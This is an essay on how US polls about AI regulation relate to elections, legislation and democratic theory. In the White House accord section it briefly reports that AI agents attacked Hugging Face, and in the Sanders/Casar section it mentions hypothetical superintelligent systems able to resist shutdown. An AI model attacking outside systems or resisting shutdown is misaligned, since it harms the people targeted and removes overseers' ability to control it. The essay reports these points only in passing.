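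In the same AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. These figures may reflect views of Trump more than views of AI. Pew Research Center found nearly the same split in July on his performance as president, with 64% of adults disapproving and 34% approving.

Democrats gained little from this. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. A voter who cared mainly about AI would therefore have had no obvious party to choose.

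### Did AI move votes in November?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. Talking Points Memo also reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres. These results don't show how the country as a whole would vote on AI. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Places that held such votes probably already had strong local opposition.

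Some evidence suggests that data centres helped Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. However, the survey preceded the election, and some people may have adopted their preferred candidate's view of data centres rather than chosen the candidate because of it.

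The exit poll gives reason to doubt that the effect was large. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory chiefly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump, including his tariffs and the war with Iran. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and CBS News (2026) reports about the same share for the cost of living, so "over half" for AI data centres was not unusually high.

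Campaign spending doesn't settle the question either. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two networks of political groups backed candidates with opposite aims:

| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, backed in part by Anthropic | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future, backed by Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

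The second network backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not show that voters wanted less regulation. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that one of the network's first advertisements praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned "American technology investment" but not AI. Anyone who voted for him because of that advertisement was not voting on AI rules. Both networks also stayed out of most general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

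Public First and Leading the Future opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to NDTV Profit. One primary cannot show how voters feel about AI laws, especially when both sides advertised so heavily.

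The election could still affect legislation if politicians believe that AI as an issue moved votes. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted after the election that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money. He has an interest in members believing this, but his prediction might come true if they do.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was an early attempt to impose state safety rules on the largest AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

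Supporters and opponents of the bill could both cite polls. In the AI Policy Institute's surveys that summer, roughly six to seven in ten California voters supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported 28% in favour and 46% against. The institute told respondents about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, while the Chamber warned them of fines on small start-ups and jobs leaving the state, and gave no argument for the bill.

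The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the institute's. The main requirements applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million modifying one that was already covered. Few small start-ups could afford either. But the institute's question was not neutral either, because it began with benefits that almost anyone would want.

Legislators who voted for the bill could cite the institute's poll and Newsom could cite the Chamber's. Because the polls disagreed, either outcome would have matched one of them, so the match doesn't show that a poll changed anyone's decision. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered models based on their size and cost, even if they weren't used in risky settings. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill.

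A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law that Anthropic had endorsed and that does not require audits. There is no evidence that Californians had become much more supportive of regulation in the meantime, so the bill's narrower scope and the weaker opposition from companies better explain why he signed. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, won a U.S. House seat in November 2026 with help from Public First.

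### Federal attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that campaigned against the provision, found about three opponents for every supporter. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

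The outcome here matched public opinion closely, but other factors also contributed to it. Republican governors and many state attorneys general objected to losing power over their own laws, and would probably have done so regardless of public opinion. Child-safety groups campaigned against the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, withdrew from a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz shortly before the vote. Cruz had championed the provision but voted to remove it once its defeat was certain, so the 99 votes for removal overstate how many senators objected to it.

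Proving that public opinion changed the outcome would require evidence that senators would have voted differently if the public had supported the ban. The vote alone cannot show this, but private polling or accounts from senators' staff might.

In December 2025, Trump continued the effort against state AI laws by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, although an order cannot repeal them. By spring 2026 his administration was pushing for a single federal framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Whether such a framework should override state laws became a central dispute between the rival political groups, UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports.

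The 2025 polling is a weak guide to this newer dispute because the ten-year ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Someone could oppose that but accept a strict national law. Congress had not passed a framework by the time of the midterms. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute.

Campaign money also did not guarantee support for the industry's position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida in November, but NDTV Profit reports that he publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

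### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. It provides for some of the outside scrutiny that people want, but not the legal obligation that a majority of likely voters preferred in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

Public opinion may have influenced the decision to sign something. The midterms were five weeks away, two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. But the attack was itself a reason for the government to act, and leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The timing therefore doesn't show which of these influenced the decision.

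Other factors better explain why the accord was voluntary. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. A president can also reach a voluntary agreement without Congress, and companies that sign one may hope to avoid a stricter law.

Passing such a law would be much harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and if the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override him. As NDTV Profit notes, opponents can block or weaken a law much more easily than supporters can pass one. The 60-vote requirement also protects state AI laws, since a separate bill to override them would normally have to meet it.

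The Democratic victory does not remove this obstacle. The Cato Institute expects the White House to resist broad AI regulation, and thinks narrower bipartisan bills on matters such as chatbots and children's online safety have better prospects. A large majority of people polled could therefore support required testing of powerful models throughout the next Congress without it becoming federal law.

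## How far polls should guide policy

Congress may not pass a law on testing AI models even when most Americans want one. Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) argues that polls often show majority support for a policy years before politicians write it into a bill, and that AI safety is following the same path as marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance. But Congress has not legalised marijuana nationwide, limited its own members' terms or created universal health insurance, so a policy with majority support can wait for decades. The comparison also leaves open whether politicians should have acted sooner.

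The argument that they should act on a poll majority has four premises:

1. People hold a real opinion.
2. Their opinion is about the measure that lawmakers would vote on.
3. They understand the measure well enough for their opinion to deserve weight.
4. On a question of this kind, what the majority wants carries authority.

If all four are true, the poll gives a lawmaker a reason to adopt the measure, though other considerations, such as cost, could outweigh it. If the first is false, there is no opinion to follow. If only the second is false, the poll may still be a reason to adopt a different measure.

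### Real opinions and coin flips

The classic case against the first premise comes from interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

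He concluded that most people either had a fixed opinion on a question or answered it at random. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, this theory explained the changes in people's answers almost perfectly. For the typical question, suppose a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else flips a coin. The share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so about 70% of the public would have had no real opinion.

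The public as a whole can have a stable opinion even if many of its members do not. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, the result changed by less than six percentage points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect swings back and forth, only 18% showed any. Page and Shapiro think this is partly because random answers cancel out.

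Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people polled have real opinions and favour a law by 210 to 90, while the other 700 guess and split evenly. The poll would find 560 in favour and 440 against. Repeating it would give roughly 56% in favour each time, and the majority would match that among people with real opinions, even though most respondents were guessing.

Converse and his critics can therefore both be right. But the 300 people who decide the result in this example may not be typical. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus argues that because some groups know more about politics than others, collective opinion can disproportionately reflect those groups' views. This undermines a common defence of polls, that they give every citizen an equal voice.

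Polls on AI show the stability that Page and Shapiro would expect. Support for banning exports of powerful models to adversaries, for example, barely changed across three AI Policy Institute surveys in eight months. But each survey sampled different people, so the results cannot show how many individuals would change their answers. A pollster could find out by asking the same people twice, a few months apart.

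The size of the majorities is better evidence. In June 2026, 71% of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests and 13% opposed it. If people without an opinion split evenly, no more than 13% of respondents can have guessed on each side, which leaves at least 58% who really support the bill. They may not split evenly, because someone with no opinion may choose whatever sounds safest, and "safety tests" sounds safer than the alternative. Still, guessing would have to be common and very one-sided to create a majority this large. The first premise is therefore fairly secure for testing, but much less so for open weights, on which 30% took neither side in 2023, and for customer checks, on which nobody seems to have polled the public.

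*Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) argues that researchers should pay at least as much attention to convictions as to non-attitudes. In Verasight's June survey, 53% of adults chose "strongly support" when asked about independent review of the most powerful models. That suggests some conviction, although respondents can tick "strongly" without giving anything up.

### From "safety testing" to a bill

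A poll on the general idea of AI testing doesn't show how many voters would support a specific bill. A bill has to define which models it covers, who tests them, how long the tests may take and the penalties for companies that break the rules. It might also override state laws. Suppose 71% of voters like the general idea, but the choice of testers, the time limit, the penalties and the effect on state laws each put off a tenth of the remaining supporters. Support would fall to 71% × 0.9⁴, or about 47%. The same choices could win over some people who were opposed or unsure, so the true figure might be higher.

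Polls that name a real proposal are only slightly better guides to policy. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The plan would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that could surpass human thinking and resist shutdown. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents in favour. But someone who wanted only the regulator might have supported the whole plan. The result also does not show that voters prefer this plan to a milder one.

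Page and Shapiro concede that questions asking only whether people favour or oppose one policy cannot show which of several policies the public likes best. A pollster can instead compare every pair of options and look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. There may be no such winner, because majorities could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The AI Policy Institute's June survey includes all three comparisons between its main options, and safety standards easily beat both a temporary ban and no regulation. This is better evidence for standards than a single favour-or-oppose question would be, although the survey compares broad approaches rather than specific bills.

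A defender of polls could reply that elections are even less specific. Althaus points out that Bill Clinton won the 1992 presidential election with 43% of the vote on a turnout of 55%, and that a victory does not show which of the winner's policies people wanted. Few people would say this took away Clinton's right to propose laws, since a lawmaker who needed public approval for every clause could never act.

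This reply is right about lawmakers' freedom to act, but support for testing does not show support for a particular bill. A senator can fairly tell opponents that most voters want companies to have to test their models, but no pollster has measured whether most voters want her bill, with its 90-day limit and its new agency.

### How much people need to understand

Few voters could explain how to test whether a model helps with bioweapons. One defence of following public opinion anyway is that many people together can judge better than each of them alone. Page and Shapiro cite the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to majority votes on questions with a right answer. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. The theorem is also much less reassuring when people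 make the same mistake because they all saw the same misleading news story. It is therefore a poor defence of public opinion on a new technology that most people learn about from a few sources.

Page and Shapiro argue that people can also rely on cues from groups and experts they trust. Support for testing was about as high among people who had read a balanced briefing as among those who had not. However, Page and Shapiro also found that experts in the news can move public opinion a great deal, and they ask who pays for those experts. The question applies to AI, where companies and campaigners fund much of the research and commentary.

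A different reply is that voters don't need to understand the technical details. On this view, citizens decide what a policy should achieve and how much risk is acceptable, and experts work out how to achieve it. A passenger can demand that planes almost never crash without knowing how to inspect an engine. Converse's results partly support this division of labour, since people's answers were steadier on job guarantees than on the methods of foreign policy.

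Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, whom Althaus quotes, disagree. They think polls also contain some specific instructions. For example, they thought the public wanted universal health insurance and wanted employers to help pay for it. On AI, voters prefer independent testers to company testers, which is a preference about means. But polls give much less guidance about who should be in charge.

### Firm on oversight, open on the overseer

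*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND. Respondents rated how important it was that a "responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that match or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated it 6 or higher and 48% gave it a 10.

The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships.

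Sargent and colleagues treat people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion or not wanting to give one, but some may have meant that they distrusted every option. The difference matters because a government can try to inform people who have no opinion, while people who distrust every institution might reject whichever one it chose. The two questions also cover different jobs, and someone could want the government to inspect AI systems without wanting it to run them.

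The wording of the first question also made agreement easy, because each respondent could imagine a "responsible entity" they trusted. The disagreement appeared only when they had to name one. So the 78% is good evidence that people want somebody to oversee powerful AI, but it is not a mandate for any particular overseer.

Other pollsters found the same pattern. In Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), 91% of 2,840 voters wanted at least some government regulation, but 43% said the companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Some of the 43% may have meant that companies must answer for their products, as airlines do, and not that they should write their own rules. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation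 by 80% to 19%. In the same poll, 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulation, and 51% gave the federal government that much.

### Where aims and means cannot be separated

Most people support the aim of customer checks, which is to keep powerful models away from criminals and hostile governments. Experts can judge which documents are hard to forge and how much computing power an attacker would need, but they cannot settle how strict the checks should be. Suppose experts estimate that a strict check would stop 90 of 100 dangerous customers and shut out 20,000 honest people who lack the right documents, while a looser one would stop 60 and shut out 2,000. Whether stopping 30 more dangerous customers is worth excluding 18,000 more honest ones is a value judgment, and citizens have as much right to make it as engineers do.

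Privacy is even harder to fit into the division of labour. Some people object to uploading a passport even if the system works perfectly and nobody steals the scan. Avoiding the identity check is one of their aims, so the check is more to them than a means with side effects. A poll with questions only about keeping models from "bad actors" misses this objection.

Staged release raises a similar problem. Experts can estimate how long defenders need to repair software before attackers get a similar tool. But someone must also decide whether hospitals, banks or the military should get the model first, and whether a company should make that choice. Those decisions protect some people before others, and may also give them a commercial advantage. A legislature that left these decisions to technical experts would give those experts power over who benefits.

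Citizens also can't sensibly set an acceptable level of risk without knowing what they would give up for it. A voter might want the chance of catastrophe kept to one in a million, then accept one in 100,000 after learning that the stricter limit would delay a useful medical model by ten years. Regulators can count plane crashes to check whether an airline meets a safety target, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes, and researchers' estimates of the chance vary enormously. Voters could therefore choose a limit without any expert being able to tell whether a model meets it. Lawmakers would have to turn the limit into a rule about evidence, such as which tests a model must pass, and they would again have to judge how much doubt is tolerable.

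The division of labour between voters and specialists works best for model security. Hardly anybody has a moral preference between two ways of storing encryption keys, so voters can ask for protection against foreign spies and leave the method to specialists. But vetting employees or monitoring their messages would affect people's rights, so lawmakers should not treat these measures as purely technical.

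### Delegates and trustees

Even when the public holds a real, relevant and informed opinion, lawmakers are free to reject it. Part of the case for following the majority is mathematical. Page and Shapiro cite Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that always produces a winner or a tie, counts every voter equally, favours neither option in advance and never penalises an option for gaining a supporter. A rule that requires 60 votes out of 100 fails the third condition because it favours the status quo.

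May's proof, however, concerns votes, not polls. As Althaus puts it, elections produce collective decisions, while polls reveal only collective preferences, which have no clear standing in democratic theory. A pollster chooses the question, and most citizens never get to answer it. Polls can still be useful to a lawmaker, but she does not break any democratic rule by voting against what they show.

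Edmund Burke gave a famous defence of that freedom in 1774. His *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* addressed the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament. A colleague had said that a representative's will should be subservient to theirs, which makes the representative a delegate who carries out instructions. Burke replied that voters' wishes should have "great weight", but that a representative who gave up his own judgment to follow their opinion would be betraying them. Political theorists call a representative who uses his own judgment in this way a trustee.

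The editor's foreword in Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* explains that Burke thought political decisions required practical reasoning, and that a representative at the centre of government had better information for it than voters did. If politics were only a matter of will, he accepted, the voters' will should prevail. His argument has some force for AI, since a senator who has seen a classified report on a model's hacking abilities may have good reason to reject a bill that 70% of the public supports, or to pass one that hardly anyone has heard of.

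The argument is weaker when the representative knows no more than the voters. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials, 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Legislators also hear from company lobbyists more often than from ordinary citizens, so their extra information may be one-sided. A trustee who overrides a large majority should at least explain why, and voters can still remove him. Burke had lost so much support in Bristol by 1780 that he gave up the seat.

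A national poll doesn't show delegates what their own constituents want. The AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 voters would include about two people from an average House district. The institute's district polls are more useful, but they cover only a few of the 435 seats, so a member of Congress who wanted to be a pure delegate would usually have to guess.

### Consent to a shared risk

Some campaigners think the public's wishes deserve special authority on AI because everyone would bear the risk. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Under their Statement on Superintelligence, the ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development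 would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories.

One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that such AI should exist. Sanders said in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The underlying principle is consent, which also applies in medicine, where a researcher may not test a risky drug on people who have not agreed to it, even if the drug might help millions.

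But majority approval differs from individual consent. If 70% of the patients in a hospital want to join a drug trial, the researcher still can't enrol the other 30%. If AI required everyone's consent, one person could stop it, and the same rule would have stopped cars and power stations. "Strong public buy-in" is a compromise between majority approval and unanimous consent, giving the public a veto without giving one to each individual. Buy-in is a better basis for refusing a risk than for accepting one, because people who never agreed to the risk could still complain after a majority voted to accept it.

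An opponent of the ban would add that delay also harms people. Someone with an incurable disease, whom a more capable AI might help, has not consented to wait. Most people distinguish between endangering someone and failing to help them, so this objection does not defeat the argument, but it does show that keeping things as they are also exposes people to risks they did not choose.

The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the results of a national U.S. poll that accompanied it. Only 5% supported the current path of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The 64% is the relevant figure, and it is a clear majority. Max Tegmark, the institute's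 president, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because the 95% would include people who were unsure and people who would welcome fast development under some rules.

Americans seem to want a say in AI's future. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which both Democratic and Republican voters thought the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide it. However, the poll was for an organisation connected to Alex Bores, who campaigns for stricter AI laws, and few people would choose billionaires over the public. AI also came last among 13 issues the same voters said they cared about. People can believe they are entitled to a say on something they seldom think about, but AI's low ranking makes it harder to claim they are demanding one.

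### Minorities and people no pollster asks

Majorities sometimes want to restrict what a minority may say or do. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that this is true of rules on what AI systems may write. It draws on a 33-country survey by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank whose head wrote the article. In every country, fewer than half the respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, although most democracies protect such speech. The article concludes that a democracy must protect people's freedom to question authority even when the majority would rather not.

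In FIRE's own May 2025 poll of Americans, 47% put free speech in politics ahead of protecting people from misinformation, while 41% chose the opposite. But 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

These results concern content, so they are not a reason to oppose testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon. They matter if a testing agency can also fail a model for its political answers. Lawmakers who want to act on public support for testing without creating a censor could limit the tests to specific dangers, such as weapons and hacking, and let companies appeal to a court.

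FIRE treats distrust of regulators as a warning against giving them power. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) instead recommend involving several kinds of institution and improving the government's expertise. They cite a 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry, and a British poll in which 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. They also warn that rules that ignore public attitudes may lose legitimacy. Both positions are reasonable. People can consistently want regulation while distrusting regulators if they distrust AI companies more.

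Property rights also test how far a majority's authority extends. Most adults in the Verasight survey would let the government block risky AI systems. Verasight reports that 69% in the same survey would require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and that 64% still supported this when the question linked it to Sanders. Anyone who thinks the first majority obliges Congress to act has to explain why the second doesn't. They could answer that the U.S. Constitution restricts the government's power to take property without paying for it, while product-safety laws have long kept dangerous goods off the market. That is a good answer, but it relies on rights and legal tradition, so anyone who gives it accepts that a majority alone is not enough.

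Most of these polls survey only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, but a model released in California can affect hospitals in Kenya within hours. People in other countries might want more or less caution than Americans do. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, for example, the preference for safety over innovation was stronger in the United States than in India or China.

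A member of Congress answers to American voters and may reasonably put their interests first. But she has no right to ignore serious harm to people in other countries, just as a town has no right to dump its waste in a neighbour's river, even if its residents vote to. For example, if a staged release gives only American companies early access to a powerful model, foreign hospitals may still be vulnerable when attackers get a similar one. American voters are divided on international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently.

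### What a lawmaker may infer from a poll

On release, a lawmaker can infer from polls that most voters want mandatory testing of powerful models and would like outsiders to do it. If she votes against every bill that would require testing, she owes voters an explanation. She can't infer that they want an approval board, because pollsters have combined it with other policies in their questions, or that they want models released in stages, because pollsters do not seem to have asked about that. The 2023 and 2024 polls on open weights are a reason to look into restrictions, but they don't justify a ban, because too many respondents had no view.

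Customer checks have no public mandate yet. A lawmaker can infer from polls that people want to keep powerful models from dangerous users and that many would accept checks on foreign businesses. She may still vote for checks on Americans if the expert evidence persuades her, but she would be acting as a trustee, using her own judgment rather than following public opinion, and should say so. Before writing the bill, she could commission a poll that tells people what they would have to upload, who would store it and who might lose access.

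She has more freedom on security. About 70% of likely voters want the law to require strong protection of powerful models, after reading that this could be costly and slow development, and few are likely to care which technical methods companies use. She can therefore support a legal requirement and let specialists write the standards. The polls don't show whether voters would accept military-grade security if it delayed new models by a year, so Congress itself should set limits on cost and employee monitoring.

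The strongest polling evidence relevant to safety research suggests that voters want companies to show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it. This gives lawmakers a reason to fund research on what such proof would look like, since a law requiring it is hard to enforce while nobody knows how to provide it. Lawmakers have to judge how much to spend, because no pollster has asked voters what they would pay.
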